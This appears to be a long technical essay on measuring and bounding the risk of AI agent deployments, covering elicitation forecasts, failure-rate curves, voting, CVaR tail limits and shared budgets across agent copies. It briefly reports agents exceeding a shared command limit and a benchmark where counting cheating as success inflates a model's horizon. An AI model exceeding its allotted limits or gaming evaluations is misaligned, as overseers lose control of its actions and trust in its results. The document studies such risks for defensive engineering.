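Most of this risk usually comes from a few queries, so the forecast extrapolates the highest elicitation probabilities. The method assumes that $\ln p$ shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-6}$, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The forecast is then $10^{-4.5}$ for the worst query in 10,000 and $10^{-3.4}$, or about 0.0004, for the worst in 100,000.

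Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They extrapolated from at most 1,000 queries to between 10,000 and 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

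The forecasts depend on the ten highest values in the test, so they vary from one test set to another. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers, and that the tail keeps its shape beyond the tested range. The first assumption easily fails when an agent runs for a long time, because its earlier actions determine the situations it faces later.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

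Using the same $p$ for a whole run is a strong assumption. The best-known evidence on it comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. Most of the failures METR records are failures to finish a programming task, which harm nobody, so they don't give the probability of a dangerous action. They are still evidence of how the chance of failure changes as tasks get longer.

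In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Its success rate then halves each time the task lengthens by the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The model predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and a 99% horizon about 1/70 as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so the predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes. The measured value was 15. More generally, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, while a constant failure rate predicts about three times.

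Human success rates fell much more slowly than a constant rate predicts. People succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant rate predicts 0.4% there. (Ord's paper prints 6.25%, because it halves the success rate once per doubling of the time instead of once per half-life.)

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The Weibull distribution, a more flexible curve, gives a success rate of $\exp(-(t/s)^k)$, where $s$ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if $k = 1$, falls during the task if $k < 1$ and rises if $k > 1$. Fits to METR's data gave a $k$ of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The value of $k$ matters most at high reliability. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon is 35 minutes if $k = 1$ and about two minutes if $k = 0.6$. Ord concluded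 that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". A falling failure rate of this kind would still not keep the success rate above a fixed positive level over unlimited time, since $\exp(-(t/s)^k)$ tends to 0 as $t$ grows for every positive $k$.

But a curve over many tasks can fall this way even if the failure rate within each task is constant. Suppose half of the tasks have a failure rate of 0.1 per hour and half have a rate of 2 per hour. The average rate among runs that have not yet failed is 1.05 per hour at the start and 0.11 after three hours, only because almost all runs on the hard tasks have failed by then. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the fitted curves can never rule out a rate that is constant, or even rising, within each task.

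Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two runs of length $t$ both succeed as often as one run of length $2t$, even when tasks differ in difficulty. If the rate rises, the two short runs both succeed more often than the long one does. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model for which the evidence clearly favored a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data set, the evidence favored a rising rate. In the newer data set, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with human workers.

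The test assumes that runs are independent once the task is fixed, and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. It also can't distinguish a rising failure rate from tasks whose difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need to do them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a reason to take the second explanation seriously. It estimates that tasks of 2 to 30 human minutes are all about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range, which makes human time an uneven scale for measuring a failure rate.

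According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes solved about a third of the tasks of similar length on every attempt and another third on none. Much of the variation in outcomes therefore comes from the task rather than chance, so repeated runs of the same task provide less evidence than runs of different tasks. If runs of the same task always had the same outcome, six runs without a failure on each of METR's 228 tasks would count as 228 trials, not 1,368, and the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 1.3% instead of 0.2%.

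Experiments that vary the number of steps measure the rate more directly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) recorded 10,664 runs by nine models. A curve with a constant failure rate per step fitted best of three candidates in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success mostly stayed near perfect up to some length and then collapsed. If the rate is constant, an owner can extrapolate from short runs, since 99% success at 20 steps means about 95% at 100, but short runs don't predict a collapse.

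Time horizons have become harder to measure. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR then added longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models now finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. Even 99% reliability is far below what a deployment of a million steps needs.

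### Repair and voting

The compounding formula treats every failure as final, but people and machines can often correct mistakes. If a check catches 99% of errors in time to undo them, an error rate of 0.0001 per step becomes a rate of 0.000001 for lasting errors. Over 10,000 steps, the risk of at least one lasting error falls from 63% to 1%. That risk reaches 63% again after a million steps, so repair at this fixed success rate lengthens the safe horizon a hundredfold but doesn't make it infinite.

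Voting can do better, because the number of votes can grow with the horizon. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, ask a language model for the same step repeatedly until one answer is ahead of every other by $k$ votes. In the worst case, all wrong answers agree. Let $p$ be the probability that a single answer is wrong. Take any sequence of votes in which the wrong answer wins, and swap every vote. In the new sequence the right answer wins, and this sequence is $((1-p)/p)^k$ times as likely, because it has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones. The vote therefore goes wrong with probability

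$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

For $p = 0.01$, each additional vote of lead divides the error by about 99:

| Required lead $k$ | Error per step | Chance of any error in 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 0.0001 | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 66% |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.0000000001 | 0.01% |

At $k = 4$, a step takes only about 4.1 answers on average. The lead required for a given total risk grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the summable schedule is practical too. With $\delta = 0.01$, the lead must rise from 2 at the first step to 8 at the millionth.

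The 1,048,575 steps are the moves in a Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. Meyerson and colleagues solved it without an error, using the small model GPT-4.1-mini and $k = 3$. Each call received the strategy and the current position, and made one move. This splitting is essential because only answers that match exactly are counted together as votes. At $p = 0.01$, giving each call 1,000 moves would cost more than 10,000 times as much. The puzzle also has one right move at every step, and the program could check it. Most of an agent's work has neither property, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important problems can be split this finely.

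### Irreversible steps and shared errors

An agent cannot undo an error in an irreversible step. Suppose 1,000 of a million steps are irreversible and each independently goes wrong with probability 0.0001. The chance that at least one of them goes wrong is 9.5%, however well the agent repairs errors in the rest. Voting can protect these steps because it happens before the action, so an owner could use most of the votes on them. This works only if voting has no side effects. If the agent can check a command only by running it, every vote is another irreversible step. Irreversible steps may not be rare, since Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels mark about a fifth of agent tools as irreversible.

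The arithmetic also assumes that the votes are independent. If errors in the puzzle had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The actual number was much higher when the program accepted long, rambling answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers removed many of the shared errors, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting. If 60% of the model's answers to a step are the same wrong one, voting raises that answer's chance of winning to 77% with a lead of 3 and 98% with a lead of 10.

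Shared errors limit how far voting can reduce the risk. If all the votes on a step go wrong together with probability one in a million, a million steps include at least one such error with probability 63%, whatever the value of $k$. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question for each vote or using different models, which may make shared errors less likely. Keeping the total risk to 1% over a million steps requires the probability of a shared error to be below one in a hundred million per step. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300 million steps without a shared error.

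## Tail risk of the total cost

Neither a failure probability nor an expected total shows how bad the worst runs are. Suppose one deployment always has a total cost of 10, and another has a total cost of 1,000 with probability 1% and zero otherwise. Both have an expected cost of 10, but a tail-risk limit can allow the first and rule out the second because it applies only to the worst runs.

### Value-at-risk and CVaR

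Let $C$ be the total cost of a run and $\alpha$ a small fraction, such as 5%. The value-at-risk, $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)$, is the smallest number that $C$ exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$, and is called the 95% value-at-risk when $\alpha = 5\%$. Requiring $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) \le B$ is the same as requiring that a run exceed the budget $B$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The conditional value-at-risk, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)$, is the average cost in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs.

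| Deployment | Expected cost | 95% value-at-risk | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 with probability 1%, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0 | 200 |

In the second deployment, the worst 5% of runs consist of the 1% that cost 1,000 and another 4% that cost nothing, so their average cost is $0.01 \times 1{,}000 / 0.05 = 200$. By value-at-risk this deployment looks better, and it still would if the rare cost were a million.

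Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, warn against the common shortcut of averaging all outcomes at least as bad as the value-at-risk. Here the value-at-risk is 0, so the shortcut averages over every run and gives 10. The correct calculation includes only enough of the runs at the value-at-risk to fill the fraction $\alpha$.

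CVaR is never below value-at-risk, so a CVaR limit of $B$ also keeps the probability of exceeding $B$ to at most $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the expected cost, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0, it approaches the worst-case cost. Between these extremes, the limit still allows a sufficiently rare catastrophe. For example, with $\alpha = 5\%$ and a limit of 50, an otherwise harmless agent may cause a harm of 1,000,000 with a probability of 2.5 in a million.

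### Tail limits on single steps

Suppose that each of 100 independent steps has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1. The 95% value-at-risk of each step is 0, so every step meets a value-at-risk limit of 0. But the run has a 63% chance of at least one loss, and the 95% value-at-risk of the total loss is 3.

CVaR does better because it is subadditive:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X + Y) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Y).$$

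This holds because, over the runs with the worst 5% of totals, the average of $X$ is at most its average over its own worst 5%, and the same is true of $Y$. Each of the 100 steps has a CVaR of $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$, so the CVaR of the total is at most 20.

If the steps are independent, the true CVaR is about 3.4, so the bound is almost six times too high. But if 1% of runs lose at every step and the rest never lose, the total is 100 with probability 1% and its CVaR is exactly 20. Per-step CVaR limits bound the total's CVaR even when the dependence between steps is unknown.

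### Why the policy needs the cost so far

Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, made CVaR practical to minimise. In terms of cost, their formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_z \left( z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(C - z,\ 0)] \right).$$

Raising $z$ by one unit adds 1 to the first term and subtracts $\Pr(C > z)/\alpha$ from the second. The two effects balance when $C$ exceeds $z$ with probability $\alpha$, which happens at the value-at-risk. For the deployment with the rare cost of 1,000, the best $z$ is 0 and the formula gives $0 + 20 \times 10 = 200$.

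For a fixed $z$, the agent minimises an ordinary expectation in which costs count only once the total has passed $z$, so the best action depends on the total so far. Suppose the first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. The agent then chooses between a certain cost of 4 and a gamble that costs 12 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing.

| Policy | CVaR, worst half of runs |
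|---|---|
| Always the certain cost | 14 |
| Always the gamble | 12.8 |
| Certain cost after a 0, gamble after a 10 | 12.4 |

After a first cost of 10, the run is already among the worst half whatever happens next. From then on, only the average remaining cost matters, so the gamble, which averages 2.4, is better than the certain cost of 4. Meggendorfer (2022), in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, proved in general that once the total has passed the value-at-risk, it is optimal to minimise the expected remaining cost. A policy that is optimal for CVaR therefore stops being cautious when a run is going badly. In the example, it would also prefer a 0.1% chance of a further cost of 3,000, which averages 3, to the certain cost of 4.

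### Time inconsistency

An agent that reapplied the same CVaR criterion to the remaining cost after the first step would choose differently. Over the worst half of outcomes, the gamble costs $0.2 \times 12/0.5 = 4.8$ on average, more than the certain 4, so the agent would take the certain cost whether the first step cost 0 or 10. That is the policy whose CVaR at the start is 14. CVaR of the total cost is not time-consistent, meaning that a policy can be better from every possible next state without being better now.

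Applying CVaR at each step to that step's cost plus the CVaR of all later costs makes the measure time-consistent. For the 100 independent steps, this nested measure gives 20 instead of 3.4, because it in effect assumes the worst 5% at every step. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to models with uncertain probabilities, explains that under fairly general assumptions, the only time-consistent measures that depend solely on the distribution of the total cost are the entropic ones, which take the logarithm of an average of exponentials. If the measure must also be coherent, which requires subadditivity among other conditions, only the expected value and the worst case remain.

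### A popular shortcut that fails

Planning with the total cost so far requires a copy of each state for every possible total. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed a now widely adopted method that instead tracks a risk level between 0 and 1, the share of runs through a state that belong to the overall tail. In the example above, the risk level is 0 after a first cost of 0 and 1 after a first cost of 10, which averages to the required half.

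Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this method can give wrong answers however finely it divides the risk levels. In their counterexample, restated here from rewards to costs with 100 added to each, an agent starts in state X or Y with equal probability. State Y costs 90. In X the agent chooses between a certain cost of 100 and a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. Over the worst half of runs, the certain cost gives a CVaR of 100 and the gamble gives 114. The method returns 96, which no policy achieves.

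The error arises because the method fixes how the tail divides between X and Y, picks the best action in X for that division, and only then looks for the worst division. In reality, the agent chooses an action first, and that action determines how the tail divides. In another example, the method assigns a CVaR reward of 100 to an action whose true value is 0 and chooses it over one worth 50. The loss can be arbitrarily large. The affected algorithms include some for planning the motion of automated vehicles.

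The calculation is correct for a fixed policy, so a verifier that recomputes the policy's CVaR will detect the overstatement, but it will not find the better policy. Methods that track the total so far are also correct, and a similar decomposition works for value-at-risk. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives a further reason to track the total. In its example, three starting risk levels all lead to a level of 0.5 in the same state but require three different actions there, so no single policy based on risk levels is optimal for all of them.

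### What a verifier can compute

The difficulty depends on which cost the limit covers. Křetínský and Meggendorfer studied costs incurred once, on reaching a final state, and long-run average costs. With only one type of cost, they find the best CVaR in an MDP in polynomial time by solving a linear program for each possible value-at-risk. Adding limits on the expectation and the value-at-risk still takes polynomial time, although the best policy may then have to randomise. With several types of cost, each with its own CVaR limit, the problem is NP-hard.

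Accumulated costs are harder, because the number of possible totals can be exponential in the size of the model. For non-negative costs, *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020) gives a pseudo-polynomial algorithm. It tracks the total up to a threshold that runs exceed with probability below $\alpha$, then minimises the expected remaining cost. If weights can be positive or negative, so that gains offset costs, an exact algorithm would also decide whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence ever becomes negative. That question had been open for decades when the paper appeared.

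Meggendorfer gives two algorithms for the tail risk of the total cost until a goal is reached, one using value iteration and the other linear programming. Both take exponential time in the worst case, but tests show that this is not typical. On a robot-navigation model with 12,796 states, value iteration took 221 seconds to compute the expected cost of the worst 10% of runs, against 15 seconds for the expected cost of all runs. Linear programming ran for more than an hour on the worst 10%. On a network-protocol model with 138,130 states, value iteration took 3 seconds for either measure.

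*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves that, over a finite horizon, an algorithm can always check a CVaR limit on the total, even if the transition probabilities are uncertain and the agent sees only part of the state. It also shows how to approximate the best value for discounted sums to any precision, since later steps hardly change the sum.

### Training with tail limits

Most safe reinforcement learning methods limit the expected cost of an episode. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the cost of the worst episodes under this approach. They ran each trained policy on simulated robots for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a cost budget of 25, and averaged the costs of the ten most costly episodes. On three navigation tasks, this average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget for five standard methods.

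The paper's title describes only part of this result, because eight of the nine combinations of method and task already exceeded the budget on average. The exception, a method called CPO, averaged 19 but had a worst-10% cost of 139, and it earned little reward. Some results from their experiments, each averaged over three training runs:

| Task | Method | Reward | Mean cost | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
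| Navigation (PointGoal1) | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| Navigation (PointGoal1) | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| Navigation (PointPush1) | OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| Running (HalfCheetah) | SAC-Lagrangian | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
| Running (HalfCheetah) | OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's variant, OQ-SAC, penalises the predicted CVaR of future cost. In the running tasks, where each step above a speed limit costs 1, it kept the worst 10% within the budget in every training run on three of four robots. Training with a lower limit on the expected cost also kept the worst 10% within the budget there, in a comparison with one run per setting. In navigation, no method kept the worst 10% within the budget on any task. Across 38 further runs with stricter or tail-based constraints, reward fell towards zero as the penalties grew, while the cost of the worst 10% stayed above about 130.

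In four of those 38 runs, the agent's state included the unspent share of its budget, which is the memory the theory requires. But training penalised the agent only after it had overspent, and nothing stopped it from overspending. Discounting may also have contributed, because OQ-SAC learns from costs discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, whereas the evaluation adds up undiscounted costs.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a tail limit can be met when safe episodes with high reward are common. In one navigation task, only 7% of OQ-SAC's episodes stayed within the budget. They add that their evidence cannot rule out other differences between running and navigation as the explanation.

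Researchers also train language models to reduce tail risk, but they measure that risk per response. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, maximises the average score from a model of people's preferences. *Risk-averse* versions maximise the average over only the worst-scoring fraction of responses. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this beat the usual method on its measures of sentiment and toxicity, but made the text slightly less natural. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) modifies a method that limits the expected harmfulness of responses, replacing that limit with a comparison to a reference model. For every level of harm, the trained model should exceed that level no more often than the reference does. If training achieves this, the trained model's CVaR per response is no higher than the reference's at every $\alpha$,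 but the limit is weak if the reference is harmful.

When a conversation or an agent's task runs to hundreds of responses, limits of this kind apply to each response separately. Because CVaR is subadditive, the CVaR of the total cost can be as high as the sum of the CVaRs of the individual responses.

### Few runs inform the tail

A CVaR estimate over the worst 5% of runs uses only five of every hundred. This makes training inefficient, which *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses by sampling low-scoring outputs more often. Using so few runs also makes tests unreliable. In 100 test runs of the deployment that costs 1,000 with probability 1%, there is a 37% chance that the costly case never appears, which gives an estimate of 0, a 37% chance that it appears once, which gives the correct value of 200, and a 26% chance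 that it appears more than once, which gives an estimate of 400 or more.

*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) puts confidence bounds on such estimates, using an inequality that limits how far the simulated distribution can lie from the true one. However many runs there are, a cost that never appeared in them could be any size, so an upper bound on CVaR also needs a maximum possible cost. In the running tasks that maximum is 1,000. If 100 episodes show no cost, the rule of three still allows a 3% chance of a costly episode, and the worst 10% could then average 300, twelve times the budget. By the same rule, ruling out a breach of the budget would take 1,200 episodes without any cost.

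A hard budget avoids this estimation problem. If a gate stops the agent at 50 changes, the CVaR is at most 50 for every $\alpha$, with no assumptions about probabilities. But the gate also blocks useful work. Suppose the network agent normally changes 30 settings, but in 1% of runs an outage requires it to change 80. The gate would stop each of those repairs after 50 changes, perhaps with the network half restored. A CVaR limit of 50 over the worst 5% of runs would allow the repairs, because the average over those runs is $(0.01 \times 80 + 0.04 \times 30)/0.05 = 40$.

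A looser gate works well with a CVaR limit, because a gate at 100 lets the repairs finish and caps the cost of anything the tests missed. By the rule of three, after $N$ test runs, the probability of a run costlier than all of them is at most about $3/N$. If no run can cost more than $M$, such runs add at most $3M/(0.05N)$ to the CVaR. To keep that addition to 10, the difference between 40 and the limit of 50, we need 6,000 test runs if the agent can change all 1,000 settings, and 600 with the gate at 100.

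## Limits shared by many copies of one AI policy

A gate that stops one agent after 100 changes does not limit a second agent with its own gate. Operators can start thousands of copies of the same policy, and the copies' limits add up. If 10,000 copies may each change one setting, they can make 10,000 changes in total without any copy exceeding its limit. If the owner meant to allow 50 changes to the whole network, that is 200 times as many as intended.

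### Properties of sets of trajectories

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named conditions that cannot be checked one trajectory at a time. An ordinary trajectory property is a set of permitted trajectories, and a system satisfies it if every trajectory the system can produce is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted *sets* of trajectories, and a system satisfies it if the set of all trajectories the system can produce is one of those sets.

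One of their examples is a service agreement that limits the mean response time over all runs to one second. Suppose that one run in 1,000 takes 100 seconds and the others take half a second. The mean is about 0.6 seconds, so the system complies. If the others took 0.95 seconds, the mean would be about 1.05 seconds and the system would violate the agreement, even though the slow run took the same time. No finite collection of logs can prove a violation, because enough additional quick runs would bring the mean back under one second.

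Restricting a system can never make it violate an ordinary property it already satisfies, because every remaining trajectory was permitted before. Restriction can make it violate a hyperproperty, such as a one-second limit on mean response time across runs. For example, a safety filter that blocks most of the quick runs can raise the mean above one second.

### One system or separate runs

The simplest way to specify a limit shared by many copies is to treat all the copies as one system. Its state contains every copy's state and one remaining budget $r$, which decreases when any copy makes a change. The limit is then an ordinary budget on the joint trajectory.

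Alternatively, the specification can treat the copies as separate runs of one policy and require that any $k$ trajectories of the policy stay within $B$ together. Writing $C(\tau)$ for the total cost of trajectory $\tau$, this is the hyperproperty

$$C(\tau_1) + C(\tau_2) + \dots + C(\tau_k) \le B \quad \text{for all } \tau_1, \dots, \tau_k.$$

The trajectories in the formula need not differ, because several copies can do the same thing. The worst case is therefore $k$ copies of the highest-cost trajectory, so the formula holds exactly when no trajectory costs more than $B/k$. With $B = 50$ and $k = 10{,}000$, no copy may change anything. Copies can share a small budget usefully only if they exchange information while they run, for example through a common counter. In that case the right model is the joint system.

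Hyperproperties are more useful when the harm comes from a combination of runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into $k$ shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. A run that outputs one share reveals nothing about the secret, but $k$ runs together can reveal it.

### Checking k copies at once

A hyperproperty is $k$-safety if at most $k$ finite prefixes are enough to prove any violation. Clarkson and Schneider proved that self-composition reduces such a property to an ordinary safety property. The verifier builds a system whose state is a list of $k$ states, one for each copy, and checks that no reachable list is bad. For the secret, a list is bad if the copies have together output all $k$ shares.

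If one copy has 1,000 states, two copies have a million combinations of states and ten copies have $10^{30}$. *Property Directed Self Composition* (2019) explains that the order in which the copies take their steps also affects how hard the proof is. Suppose we want to prove that two runs of a loop on the same input give the same total. If the copies take turns round by round, it is enough to show that their totals agree after each round. If one copy finishes before the other starts, the proof has to describe exactly what the loop computes.

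When the copies are identical and the property treats them alike, the verifier can record how many copies are in each state instead of which ones. For 10,000 copies with three states each, this reduces about $10^{4771}$ combinations to about 50 million.

Verification is harder when the number of copies is unknown, because checking one copy, then two, then three never ends. If the rule about secrets must cover secrets split into any number of shares, it is not k-safety for any $k$, so no single self-composition is large enough. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds for systems of every size. A group of $n$ copies can act as a computer with $n$ memory cells, so an algorithm that covered every $n$ could decide whether any given program halts.

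A single counter shared by all copies avoids this difficulty. The earlier argument that a gate never lets $r$ fall below zero does not depend on the number of copies, so it also covers copies that start later.

### Logics that count, compare and average

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced HyperLTL, which adds the quantifiers "for all trajectories" and "for some trajectory" to LTL, so one formula can refer to several trajectories at once. If a formula uses only one of these two quantifiers, checking it takes time polynomial in the size of the model. But limiting the number of trajectories of some kind to $n$ requires comparing $n + 1$ of them, and the running time is exponential in $n$.

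*Model Checking Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and Torfah, 2019) extends HyperLTL with an operator that counts trajectories. It can require, for example, that a password checker leak at most 10 bits, meaning that the checker has at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different outputs for the same public input. Checking this in plain HyperLTL means comparing 1,025 trajectories at once, whereas the paper's algorithm needs memory that grows only with the number of digits in the limit. The operator counts distinct trajectories, so if only one trajectory leads to an outage, the count is 1 even when 10,000 copies follow it.

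HyperPCTL, a logic that Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018) defined for Markov chains, compares the probabilities of events in independent runs. Model checking it on MDPs is undecidable in general. According to *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020), the problem is decidable for policies that neither remember the past nor choose at random, which excludes any agent that keeps track of what it has spent.

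*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller logic that is easier to check, allowing only comparisons between weighted sums of probabilities. The running time is exponential only in the number of different events in the formula. An owner could use this logic to require that the expected number of copies that ever cause an outage is at most 1, by limiting the sum of the copies' probabilities of causing one. Checking this takes polynomial time because all the probabilities concern the same event. The sum gives the correct expected number even if the copies' failures depend on one another, but limiting it does not limit the chance that many copies fail together.

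Henzinger, Kebis and colleagues study numerical hyperproperties in *Quantitative Language Automata* (2025). An automaton gives each trajectory a score, such as its long-run average cost, and the specification takes the worst, best or expected score over all trajectories. If the automaton is deterministic, computing these values takes polynomial time for both long-run averages and discounted sums. If it can have several runs on one trajectory, the specification might take the lowest score among those runs and then the highest over all trajectories. No algorithm can compute this in general for long-run averages, and for discounted sums the problem is at least as hard as the universality problem for discounted-sum automata, which is still open. These automata cannot express the variance of the scores, which would show whether harm is spread evenly over trajectories or concentrated in a few.

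### Splitting the budget, sharing a ledger

The simplest way to enforce a shared limit is to split the budget among the copies before they start. Databases do this for limits such as the number of tickets on sale. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) describes a "bounded counter" in which each server holds part of the remaining amount and can use it without contacting the others. The parts never add up to more than the whole, so the limit holds even when servers lose contact.

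Splitting a shared budget among copies wastes some of it when their needs differ. If ten copies get 5 changes each, and one needs 8 while the others need 2 each, that one has to stop after 5 even though the fleet needs only 26 of its 50 changes. Ye and Tan reduce this waste by holding back 10–15% of the total and returning unused shares to a common pool.

A shared ledger lets any copy use whatever remains of the limit. Like the locked counter in Khan's experiment, it reserves the amount each action will use before the action runs. Telling the copies how much remains is not enough to keep them within the limit. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave three agents a shared limit of 20 command runs. The team exceeded it in all five trials, and in four of five when the agents could see the current count. When the software around the agents refused the 21st run, the team never exceeded the limit,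 and its average progress on the task did not fall. Five trials of one task are little evidence of how often agents exceed a limit, but refusing every run past the 20th enforces the limit by design.

Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated fifty purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to 50,000 dollars, for an owner who tolerated a total potential loss of 250,000. A price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once. With only individual limits, the loss averaged 2.4 times the tolerance, and with 1,000 agents it averaged 48 times. A ledger that counted a cautious estimate of each order's loss against the tolerance kept fleets of every size within it, by refusing 86% of the orders that followed the alert. With the ledger, the loss averaged about half the tolerance.

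### Leases and lost messages

Asking the ledger before every action is slow, and copies have to stop when they cannot reach it. As a compromise, the ledger can give a copy a lease, which is a small allowance that expires after a fixed time. The copy can use it without further requests, and if the copy crashes, the unused part returns to the ledger.

A copy that loses contact but keeps working can push the fleet over its limit. Suppose ten copies hold leases of 5 changes each, lose contact, and keep going after the leases expire. If the ledger gives the same 50 changes to ten new copies, the fleet can make 100. To prevent this, the system that carries out the changes must reject any that arrive on an expired lease, or the ledger must count unreturned leases as fully used. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves that budgets can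 hold despite crashes, repeated messages and late completions. The proof assumes, among other things, that the records survive crashes and that agents cannot bypass the gateway.

### How far a late total lets the fleet overshoot

Some fleets have no gate, and each copy stops by itself once a published total reaches $B$. Suppose there are $N$ copies, each spends at most $a$ units per step, and the total they see is $d$ steps old. All of them may still spend in the step that takes the true total to $B$ and in the $d$ steps after it. With whole-number costs, the total can therefore reach

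$$(B - 1) + (d + 1)\,N a.$$

With $N = 10{,}000$ copies, $a = 1$ change per copy per step and a budget of $B = 50$, the fleet makes 10,000 changes even with no delay ($d = 0$), because every copy sees a total of zero in the first step. A delay of five steps raises this to 60,000. The copies can stay within the budget by stopping when the published total reaches $B - (d+1)Na + 1$, but only if the budget is at least $(d+1)Na$. With the five-step delay, a budget of 100,000 would work, and the copies would stop at a published total of 40,001.

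In Mohammadi's simulation, a circuit breaker halted all purchases once the observed loss reached the tolerance. The final loss was 1.03 times the tolerance with no delay and 2.2 times with a delay of 50 time units. The rush of orders lasted 50 units, so the delayed breaker prevented almost nothing.

### Why copies fail together

Copies of one policy have the same blind spots, and the same input tends to produce the same mistake. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured this on 18,000 tasks in which one agent hands its work to another, scoring each agent separately:

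| Pair of agents | Failure rates | Both fail if independent | Both fail, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% and 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Different models, same company | 39.3% and 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% |
| Different companies | 37.9% and 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% |

Agents tended to fail on the same tasks even when they worked side by side without seeing each other's output, so bad work from the first agent could explain only some of the second agent's failures. Some shared failures may also occur because the task is hard for any agent. On tasks where at least one agent failed, both failed 90% of the time with two copies of one model, 74% with different models from the same company and 79% with models from different companies. Using different models reduced the overlap, but it stayed far above what independence predicts, and using models from different companies brought no consistent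 further improvement.

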